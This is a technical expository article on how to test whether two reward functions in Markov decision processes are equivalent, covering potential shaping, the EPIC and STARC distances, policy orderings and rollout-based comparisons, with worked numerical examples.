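# Testing whether two reward functions are equivalent in Markov decision processes

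## Reward functions and the need to compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The designer specifies the task through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Two reward functions can lead the agent to the same behaviour even if their numbers are very different, or to opposite behaviour even if their numbers are nearly the same. A test of whether one reward function can replace another must therefore do more than measure how close their numbers are.

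### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ(s' | s, a), an initial-state distribution μ₀, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, moves to state s' with probability τ(s' | s, a), and receives the reward R(s, a, s'). The environment is everything except R.

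A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. A trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one endless run through the process, and its discounted return adds up the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces when the first state comes from μ₀. A policy with the highest J is optimal, and the ranking of all policies by J is the policy ordering. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent's first action is a. The advantage function A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) measures how much better a is than what π does on average in s.

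In a small example environment, the agent can go left from the start state into a hall, where the only action leads to an end state, or go right, directly to the end state. It stays in the end state forever. R gives 0 for entering the hall, 10 for leaving it, 2 for the direct route and 0 for each step in the end state. With γ = 0.9, the left route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right route has a return of 2. A policy is determined by the probability p of going left, and its expected return is J = 2 + 7p.

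### Where the second reward comes from

Games come with a score, but most practical tasks do not, and writing a reward by hand is laborious and error-prone. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) survey the alternatives in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A program can infer a reward from demonstrations by searching for one under which an expert's behaviour scores well. It can also infer one from preferences. People pick the better trajectory from each pair they are shown, and the program adjusts R until the trajectories they picked tend to have the higher total reward. More recently, large language models have begun to write reward code.

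None of these methods determines the reward uniquely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that induce the same expert behaviour, and no number of preference comparisons can distinguish two that induce the same preferences. A learned reward will therefore rarely match the true one exactly. It usually doesn't need to, but someone still has to check that the differences are harmless.

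A benchmark's makers supply a reference reward against which learned rewards can be checked. When the true reward is too expensive to query, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests training a proxy on a large set of human data and comparing against that. Outside benchmarks there is often no reference, so learned rewards can only be compared with each other. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping reward models produced by different techniques or data sets, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at it. This reasoning depends on the methods being independent, since models trained on the same flawed judgments would also form a large group.

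Researchers commonly evaluate a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. This is called the rollout method. It requires a training run for each reward, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. Finding an optimal policy was infeasible for the environments in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which had long tasks and continuous states, so the researchers scored how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. Another option is to check the learned reward on held-out data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that good results there only show that the reward is accurate on similar data, while an agent that optimises the reward will move to situations the data did not cover.

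### Why subtraction fails

The STARC paper shows in two lines that the obvious way to compare two rewards directly, measuring the size of their difference, does not work. One such measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all possible steps. The small environment gives a numerical example of this.

| Reward | Entering the hall | Leaving the hall | Direct route | Return, left | Return, right |
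|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 100R | 0 | 1000 | 200 | 900 | 200 |
| 0.001R | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| −0.001R | 0 | −0.01 | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.002 |

The distance between R and 100R is about 1,010, although both rank left above right and rank every policy by p, whereas 0.001R and −0.001R are only about 0.02 apart and rank the policies in opposite order. Changing the multipliers can make the first distance arbitrarily large and the second arbitrarily small.

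Subtracting one reward function from another is useful when the reward values themselves matter. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only the same best action, while the strongest are distances based on subtraction, which require the whole reward to match. That requirement is too strict for testing whether two rewards lead to the same behaviour.

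Differences in scale are easy to remove by dividing each reward by its norm before subtracting. R and 100R then coincide, while 0.001R and −0.001R are as far apart as two rewards can be. But rewards can also differ harmlessly in a second way, which this division does not remove.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards for progress, because an agent that receives reward only at the very end learns slowly. Added carelessly, such rewards change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that is always safe. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and set

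R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

To see what this does to a return, write out the added terms for the first three steps of a trajectory, each with its discount:

- step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) of one line cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) of the next, the γ²Φ(s₂) likewise, and so on down the trajectory. After n steps all that survives is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to nothing as n grows, and over the whole trajectory

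G'(ξ) = G(ξ) − Φ(s₀).

The initial state s₀ is drawn from μ₀ before the agent acts, so E[Φ(s₀)] is the same for every policy. Since J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], the ordering of policies doesn't change. V^π(s) and Q^π(s, a) both decrease by Φ(s), which leaves the advantage function unchanged. The derivation doesn't depend on τ, so it holds for both random and deterministic transitions. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other added term is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

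In the small environment, let Φ be 20 at the start, 50 in the hall and 0 at the end. Entering the hall now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25, leaving it gives 10 − 50 = −40, and the direct route gives 2 − 20 = −18. The left route's return is 25 − 0.9 × 40 = −11 and the right route's is −18. Both returns have dropped by exactly 20, so the left route's is still higher by 7, even though the new reward appears to favour entering the hall and punish leaving it. In the slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as "moving reward in time", which fits this example because the agent receives extra reward on entering the hall and loses it on leaving.

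The derivation assumes that the trajectory never ends. If it stops after one step, the term γΦ(s₁) remains. For that step, R gives a reward of 0 on the left and 2 on the right, while R' gives 25 and −18, so the order is reversed. For tasks that end in a terminal state, requiring Φ = 0 there fixes the problem, and Skalse and colleagues include this requirement in their definition.

Multiplying R by a constant λ > 0 multiplies every return, and hence every J, by λ, so it cannot change which of two policies is better. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking of policies, since it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. This is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. But the constant has to apply to every step forever. Subtracting 10 from the reward for each of the three moves in the example, while leaving the end state at 0, gives the left route a return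 of −10 and the right route −8, because the subtraction applies twice on the longer route.

### Verdicts and distances

A test can answer one of two questions about a pair of rewards: are they exactly equivalent, or how far apart are they?

A yes-or-no test can wrongly label two rewards equivalent (a false positive) or wrongly label them different (a false negative). In the table above, subtraction with a cut-off of 1, for example, gives a false positive for 0.001R and −0.001R and a false negative for R and 100R.

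Whether a verdict is an error depends on which notion of equivalence is meant. Suppose the payment for leaving the hall drops from 10 to 9.9. The left route's return becomes 8.91, still far above 2, so the policy ordering in this environment stays the same. Now suppose the floor is slippery, so that going left reaches the hall only 22.3% of the time and otherwise ends in the end state with no reward. Going left is then worth 0.223 × 9 = 2.007 under the old payment, just above 2, and 1.987 under the new one, just below 2. The two rewards are equivalent in the first environment but have different best actions in the second.

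Exact equivalence is also a demanding standard for a reward that a neural network has learned from finite data. It is more useful to measure how far apart two such rewards are, with a distance that reflects the harm done by replacing one with the other. That harm is measured by regret, the return lost under one reward by following a policy chosen with another. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ reduces the return under R₁ by J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Gleave and colleagues consider the case where each policy is optimal for its own reward. Skalse and colleagues, in the STARC paper, allow any pair of policies that R₂ ranks this way and measure the loss relative to the full range of returns available under R₁. The range matters because an agent that follows −0.001R when the true reward is 0.001R loses only 0.007, even though that is the largest loss possible.

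Both errors have counterparts when a distance is used to compare reward functions. The distance can be small even though the relative regret can be large, or large even though the relative regret is always small.

Most distances used to compare reward functions are pseudometrics. A pseudometric d is never negative, gives every object distance 0 from itself, is symmetric, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x), and obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Unlike an ordinary metric, it can also be 0 between two different objects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) requires a pseudometric because different rewards can share their optimal policies. The triangle inequality makes it possible to bound a learned reward's distance from the true reward without querying the true reward again. If a proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from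 the proxy, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

Several of the tests rely on a pseudometric called the Pearson distance. It takes the Pearson correlation ρ between two quantities, here typically the two rewards' values on the same transitions, and converts it to √((1 − ρ)/2). Perfect agreement gives 0, perfect opposition gives 1, and no correlation gives about 0.71. Rescaling either quantity by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance, but shaping can. Across the four possible steps of the small environment, with equal weight on each, R and its shaped version have a correlation of −0.86 and a Pearson distance of 0.96, close to total opposition, though they rank all policies identically. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that direct comparison did worse on shaped rewards than all three of the methods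 that first remove shaping. The gap closed as the researchers added random noise to the rewards and shaping came to account for little of the difference between them.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) applies such a distance to systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on the result. The researchers removed shaping and then measured the Pearson distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three systems and about 0.3 for a fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision did not bring any of the four closer to the reference on average. Distance was also nearly uncorrelated with benchmark score (rank correlation −0.08).

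This can happen because the score on those tasks counts successful episodes, while the reference reward also gives partial credit for reaching, grasping and placing. A reward can assign that credit differently and still train an arm to complete the task. A reference reward can also describe the task poorly. On two humanoid tasks from the same paper, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the reference reward, but the human raters (two of the authors) judged all nine unnatural. Being close to such a reference would not be evidence that a reward is good.

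## What equivalence can mean

Four notions of equivalence between rewards are common, listed here from strictest to loosest:

1. The rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping.
2. They give the same policy ordering in one particular environment.
3. They have the same set of optimal policies in that environment.
4. They share at least one optimal policy there.

Each condition implies the next. Scaling and shaping do not change the ordering of policies. Two reward functions that order policies identically have the same optimal policies. With finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy always exists, so two reward functions with the same set of optimal policies share at least one. None of these implications holds in reverse, and the reason is different in each case.

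### Scaling and shaping

Gleave and colleagues call two bounded rewards equivalent if there are a constant λ > 0 and a bounded potential Φ such that

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for all states s and s' and every action a. The equation has to hold even for transitions that cannot happen in the environment at hand, and it contains neither the transition probabilities nor the initial-state distribution. Two rewards that satisfy it therefore rank policies identically however the transitions and starting states change. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, rests on this notion. It removes shaping from both rewards and then takes the Pearson distance between them.

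The discount factor appears in the equation, so it has to stay the same. In the small environment, the left route through the hall returns 9 and the direct route on the right returns 2. Shaping that reward with a potential of −100 in the hall and 0 elsewhere gives a reward of 0.9 × (−100) = −90 for entering the hall and 10 + 100 = 110 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the left route still returns −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9. With γ = 0.8, it returns −90 + 0.8 × 110 = −2, so the agent goes right, whereas under the unshaped reward the left route would return 8 and the agent would go left. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a mismatched discount can change the optimal policies in every environment where the agent's actions affect the transitions.

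*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full the converse that Ng and colleagues proved. If no potential can produce an added reward F, then there are transition probabilities and a reward R for which no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R. In that case, R and R + F are not equivalent under even the loosest of the four notions.

For example, a bonus of 8 for the direct route on the right raises its return from 2 to 10, above the left route's 9. If the reward for leaving the hall were 20 instead of 10, the left route would return 18 and would still be better after the bonus. The general argument is similar. If F is not shaping, then in some environment it adds a larger total to one course of action than to another from the same state. If, under the original reward, the other course is better by less than that difference, adding F reverses their order.

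The converse concerns bonuses that must be safe for every reward. For one particular reward, other changes can also be safe, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. In state s₁, action a₁ leads either back to s₁ or on to s₂. R₁ gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving on, R₂ gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving on, and both give 0 for everything else. If the agent stays with probability q, the expected reward for a₁ is 0.5 + 0.5q under R₁ and 1 − 0.5q under R₂. Both are positive for every q, so both reward functions rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with later occasions counting for less. The rankings are therefore identical under all transition probabilities, yet no combination of scaling and shaping turns R₁ into R₂. If equivalence means identical rankings in every environment, a test for scaling and shaping gives a false negative here.

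*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews attempts to widen the class of safe bonuses. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko let the potential vary with time, which is harmless because the terms still cancel. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the sum leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which the agent can influence through its first action. For example, if going left in the small environment has a potential of 8 and everything else has 0, the left route returns 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than the right route returns. To recover the best action, the agent has to add the potential back to its Q-values before choosing. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward into a potential of this kind, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Their own method reduces the bonus to zero by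 the end of training.

Even among safe potentials, the choice of Φ changes how quickly an agent converges and how many samples it needs, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Two equivalent rewards can therefore produce different policies if training stops early.

### The policy ordering in one environment

Skalse and colleagues catalogued the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies, its returns and several other objects, but left the policy ordering to future work. Skalse and Abate then proved that two rewards give the same policy ordering in an environment if and only if some sequence of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward for each state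 and action the same. The STARC distances build on this theorem.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. Skalse and Abate's definitions allow a discount factor of γ = 1, but their proof uses 1/(1 − γ), so it covers only γ < 1. The STARC paper, by Skalse and colleagues, restates the theorem with this restriction.

The proof relies on occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy π is a list with one number for each state and action,

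d_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the discounted number of times the agent takes a in s. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking a in s, averaged over the possible next states. Then

J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For the small environment, with p the probability of going left, the two lists are as follows.

| State and action | Occupancy d | Expected reward r |
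|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | p | 0 |
| Start, go right | 1 − p | 2 |
| Hall, leave | 0.9p | 10 |
| End, stay | 9 − 0.9p | 0 |

The occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 for every policy. Multiplying the columns and adding the products gives 2(1 − p) + 9p = 2 + 7p, the same expected return as before.

Redistribution cannot change J, because J depends on R only through r. To show that shaping and scaling account for everything else, Skalse and Abate first find the dimension of the set of occupancy measures. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Dividing d_π(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy, as long as that total is not zero. If every state is reachable, this holds for all policies that give every action positive probability, so these policies all have different occupancy measures.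 By a theorem from topology, those measures form a set with the full |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

J₁ and J₂ are linear on this region, so the contours of each are evenly spaced. If J₁ and J₂ order all points in the region identically, they have the same contours, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some a > 0. Scaling the first reward function by a and then shaping it with a constant potential of −b turns J₁ into J₂.

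That leaves pairs of rewards with exactly the same J. The list r has |S||A| entries. The occupancy measures span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 dimensions, one more than the region itself, because their entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ) and the region therefore does not contain the origin. So r can change along |S| − 1 dimensions without changing the expected return of any policy. Shaping with a potential that averages zero over the initial states preserves every expected return, and these shaping changes also form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. They are therefore the only changes to r that preserve J.

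In the small environment, r has four entries. The potentials of the three states account for three dimensions, and the remaining one is the difference between the two routes, which is 7 under R. Scaling changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so only three orderings are possible: left is better, right is better, or all policies are equal.

Overlooking scale can make rewards seem more distinct than they are. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) train agents to do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. They merge rewards that differ only by shaping, so that the search for the worst one does not waste effort moving between them. In their two-action example, this leaves only the difference between the two actions' rewards, a number from −1 to 1. They say the remaining rewards induce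 distinct policy rankings, but differences of 0.2 and 0.9 produce the same ranking. The size of the difference still matters to them because they maximise a worst-case return, which depends on scale.

The STARC paper, by Skalse and colleagues, cites an earlier result that if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in strictly opposite ways, then they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So one ordering cannot differ from another only by leaving some ties that the other breaks, unless it ties all policies. If a learned reward's ordering is even slightly off, it prefers the worse policy in at least one pair, unless it is indifferent between all policies.

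### Redistributing reward among outcomes

Suppose an action leads to state g with probability 0.8 and to state b with probability 0.2, and nothing further happens in either. One reward function assigns 1 to g and 0 to b, and another assigns 0.5 to g and 2 to b. The averages are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the two are interchangeable here, even though the second assigns more to b than to g. If the probabilities change, the averages differ.

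| Probability of g | Average with 1 for g, 0 for b | Average with 0.5 for g, 2 for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.575 |

Suppose the agent could take a guaranteed 0.9 instead of the gamble. When the probability of g is 0.8, the guaranteed 0.9 is better under both rewards. The gamble is better under the second reward at 0.5, and under the first at 0.95. Two rewards with the same ordering in one environment can therefore differ by more than scaling and shaping.

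Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For any target values chosen for the actions whose outcome probabilities change, some redistribution that is harmless under the old probabilities gives exactly those averages under the new ones. For example, making the action above worth 100 when g and b are equally likely means solving 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 100, which gives about −65 for g and 265 for b. If the probability of g only falls to 0.79, the same target requires about −1,983 and 7,937. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the rewards, so it overstates the danger for a learned reward with moderate values and an environment that changes only slightly. Skalse and Abate also expect similar transitions to give similar orderings, but leave the analysis to later work.

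The problem affects any reward inferred from behaviour that depends only on Q-values. A Q-value averages over the outcomes of an action, so no amount of such data can determine the reward for each outcome.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the average is the reward for that outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions, which it can set to any value. The slippery floor in the earlier example revealed a difference of this kind. On a dry floor, lowering the reward for leaving the hall from 10 to 9.9 has the same effect on the possible transitions as multiplying R by 0.987 and shaping it with potentials of −0.0257 at the start, −0.0286 in the hall and 0 at the end. The two changes give different rewards for going left and landing directly in the end state. Scaling and shaping give 0.0257, while the actual reward is 0. This transition never happens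 on a dry floor, but it happens 77.7% of the time on the slippery floor, where the difference is enough to reverse the ranking of the two routes.

Some researchers write the reward as R(s, a), without the next state, which leaves no reward to redistribute among next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier analyses missed part of the ambiguity in learned rewards because they used this restricted form. The restriction also complicates shaping, because γΦ(s') depends on the next state. Averaging over next states gives R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which depends only on s and a, but this reward is guaranteed to preserve the ordering only under the transition probabilities used in the average.

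### Optimal policies

For the set of optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. Its values are free, and so is the amount by which each of the other actions falls short.

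In the small environment, the optimal policies determine the whole ordering of policies because there is only one choice to make. With a third route, they no longer do. Suppose the left, middle and right routes return 9, 6 and 2 under one reward and 9, 3 and 2 under another. Both rewards rank the three routes in the same order, with left best. But a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right has an expected return of 5.5 under both rewards, which is less than the middle route's 6 under the first and more than its 3 under the second. Two rewards can also have the same best route but rank the other routes differently.

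Unlike a ranking of individual trajectories, a policy ordering therefore contains information about how much better one option is than another. Skalse and colleagues note that even error-free preference data comparing trajectories shows only which one is better, and that this is not enough to find an optimal policy when transitions are random.

The set of optimal policies is a much coarser description of a reward than the ordering of policies. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 15 possible sets of best actions per state and 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, combinations, compared with infinitely many orderings. Knowing the set of optimal policies is enough if the agent is certain to find one of them. Practical training algorithms don't guarantee this, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ordering may be prudent. The drawback is that two rewards then count as different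 even if they disagree only about policies that nobody would use.

A still weaker condition is that two rewards share at least one optimal policy. Every policy is optimal under a reward of 0 everywhere, so this reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, including R and −R. In the small environment, R and −R have no optimal policy in common, so the relation is not transitive and therefore not an equivalence relation. No pseudometric can be zero for exactly the pairs that share an optimal policy, because the triangle inequality would then put R and −R at distance 0.

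Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward trivial if it gives all policies the same expected return. Constant rewards are trivial, and so is any reward obtained from them by shaping and redistribution. Shaping the zero reward in the small environment with potentials of 20, 50 and 0 gives 25 for entering the hall, −50 for leaving it and −20 for the direct route. Although these values differ, both routes return −20. Under the policy-ordering notion, trivial rewards are equivalent only to each other. A distance that removes shaping and redistribution and then divides by the size of the remainder needs a special rule for trivial rewards, because their remainder is zero.

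### Regularised policies

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c can change the optimal policy when the training objective includes a term besides the return. One common objective is J(π) + αH(π), where α is a weight and H is the discounted sum of the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly. Another is J(π) minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the reference. In both cases, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the resulting policy as dividing α by c.

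In the small environment, an agent with the entropy term goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−7/α)) under R. If α is 7, this probability is 73% under R, almost 100% under 100R and 50.02% under 0.001R, although all three rewards order policies the same way. Shaping still leaves the agent's policy unchanged because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution are the only changes that preserve an entropy-regularised policy when α is fixed. If equivalence means producing the same regularised policy, a distance that ignores scale will therefore give false positives unless α is scaled with the reward.

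The following table lists several entries from their catalogue, together with the later result on policy orderings.

| What the two rewards must share | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Q-function of a given policy | Redistribution |
| Return of every trajectory that can occur | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all initial states; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Ranking of all probability distributions over such trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all initial states; positive scaling; any change to unreachable transitions |
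| Entropy-regularised policy with fixed α | Shaping; redistribution |
| Policy ordering | Shaping; positive scaling; redistribution |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that satisfies the condition on Ψ |

Redistributing reward among possible outcomes preserves the policy ordering but not the returns of individual trajectories. In the example with g and b, the two rewards can be distinguished from a single episode but not by any comparison of policies.

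The conditions on initial states matter when trajectories start in different places, because shaping subtracts the potential of the first state. Under R, a trajectory that starts in the hall has a return of 10, and the left route from the start has a return of 9. If the potential is 50 in the hall and 20 at the start, shaping changes these returns to −40 and −11, which reverses their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a measure of how well a reward matches human preferences, proves that shaping preserves preferences between distributions of trajectories when they have the same distribution of initial states.

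### Episodes that end

In the theory, an episode ends in a terminal state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward. Shaping would add γΦ − Φ to the reward at each step spent there, where Φ is the terminal state's potential. When γ is below 1, this term is zero only if Φ is zero, which is why terminal states must have zero potential.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general condition that the potential left at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions. When a time limit stops every episode after T steps, the remainder is γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the state the agent has reached. A potential that varies with time and reaches zero at the limit removes this dependence. So does any potential that has the same value c in all states at the limit, since the remainder is then always γᵀc. But if the agent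 can finish early, it can change γᵀc by changing the episode's length T. The same problem arises when a constant is added to every reward.

The same paper corrects the claim that shaping adds no reward for going round a loop. Going from state A to state B and back adds (γ² − 1)Φ(A) to the discounted return. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(A) = −10, the first lap adds 1.9, and repeating the loop forever adds 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10. But every endless trajectory from A gains −Φ(A) = 10 whether it loops or not, so shaping gives the agent no reason to loop.

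With γ = 1, returns are finite only under extra conditions, such as every episode ending. The shaping terms also sum to zero around any loop. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant to Φ no longer changes the shaping term, so shaping can no longer shift the reward by a constant.

### One-step episodes and language models

Developers who train a language model with a reward often treat its whole response as a single action. The state is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the episode then ends. Since the potential after the response must be zero, shaping reduces to

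R'(x, y) = R(x, y) − Φ(x),

where Φ can be any function of the prompt. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt are therefore equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues use this equivalence in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method for training a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model.

The equivalence still holds under the KL penalty usually used in this kind of training. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(R(x, y)/α), where π_ref is the reference policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies all of these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 3 and 1, and α is 2, the best policy gives the first response a probability of 73%. Adding 100 to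 both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, but doubling both raises it to 88%.

Multiplying the rewards for just one prompt by a positive number doesn't change which response to each prompt is best, but it can change the ordering of policies, even without a penalty. One policy may do better than another on that prompt and worse on a second, and the multiplication changes how much each prompt counts in the comparison.

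Preference data usually leave f(x) undetermined, because people compare two responses to the same prompt and f(x) cancels from the difference in reward. Correlating two reward models' scores across prompts can therefore be misleading. Suppose one model gives 3 and 1 to the two responses for each of two prompts, and another gives 3 and 1 for the first prompt but 103 and 101 for the second. The correlation over the four scores is only 0.02, although the two models lead to the same policy. Subtracting each prompt's average score first raises the correlation to 1.

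## Comparing the policies that the rewards produce

The rollout method evaluates a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining how that policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues note that the method was used in the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Because the method compares rewards only through the policies that training produces, its result depends on the environment and the training algorithm as well as on the rewards.

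### What a pass establishes

Call the reference reward R and the candidate R̂. The test has four steps:

1. Train a policy π̂ on R̂.
2. Run π̂ in the environment for a number of episodes.
3. Score the episodes with R and average the returns, which gives an estimate of J(π̂) under R.
4. Subtract this estimate from the return of the best policy under R. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, declare the two rewards equivalent.

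Testers rarely know the best policy, so they usually substitute one trained on R with the same algorithm.

A pass shows only that one policy, π̂, is nearly optimal under R in this environment. If training is perfect and the loss is exactly zero, π̂ is optimal under both rewards, so they share at least one optimal policy, which is the loosest of the four senses of equivalence. With a positive threshold or imperfect training, a pass doesn't guarantee that the rewards share an optimal policy.

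The result can also depend on which reward serves as the reference. In the small environment, the left route returns 9 under R and the right route returns 2. If the other reward is zero everywhere, a policy trained on R loses nothing under it, because every policy returns 0. But a policy trained on the zero reward may take either route, and it loses 7 under R if it goes right. Training on both rewards and scoring each policy under the other removes this asymmetry but doubles the training.

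Training takes the most computation. In the slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues report that rollout comparisons in a simple control task took just over four hours with three random seeds. They also list the settings the tester has to choose beforehand, including the learning algorithm, number of timesteps, batch size and learning rate. A poor choice of any of these can change the result of the comparison.

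Running the policy can also be a problem if the environment is a road or a hospital. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* reviews methods that avoid this by estimating a policy's return from data that another policy collected. Some give more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. These estimates are unbiased only if the tester knows the policy that collected the data, and they can vary widely from one data set to the next. All of these methods still require a trained policy, and the training can fail.

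### Best-response distance

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a version of the rollout loss without training error. A predictor watches a learner choose actions and produces a new reward estimate Rₜ at each of T steps. With only one state, the best-response distance between the true reward R* and these estimates is

D = maxₐ Σₜ [R*(a) − R*(bₜ)],

where bₜ is the best action under Rₜ. Each term is the reward that an agent would lose by acting on that step's estimate. For a single estimate, D is the rollout loss under perfect training. With several states, D is the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the policies that are optimal for the successive estimates.

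This distance can be small even if the estimates contain almost no information about the reward. Suppose the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed action is at most f(T). The predictor can give a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to every other action. An agent acting on these estimates copies the learner one step late, so its total loss is at most f(T) plus the loss on the first step, when it has nothing to copy. The paper's bound is 1 + f(T), or |S| + f(T) with |S| states if the predictor rewards the learner's last action in each state. If f(T) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero in both cases.

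If three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the learner has settled on the first, the predictor estimates the rewards as 1, 0 and 0, so it doesn't distinguish the second action from the third. The paper also proves that no predictor can fix this, because the learner's behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the actions it has abandoned. For every prediction algorithm, there is some learner of this kind for which the average error doesn't vanish, whether the error is the size of the difference between the rewards or the KL divergence between the noisy policies they induce.

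### Agreement on the best outcome only

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the rollout method's false positives with a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. For example, the user's reward might be 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the learned reward 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the rollout loss is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to C instead of B and loses 0.5 of the user's reward, the most it can lose.

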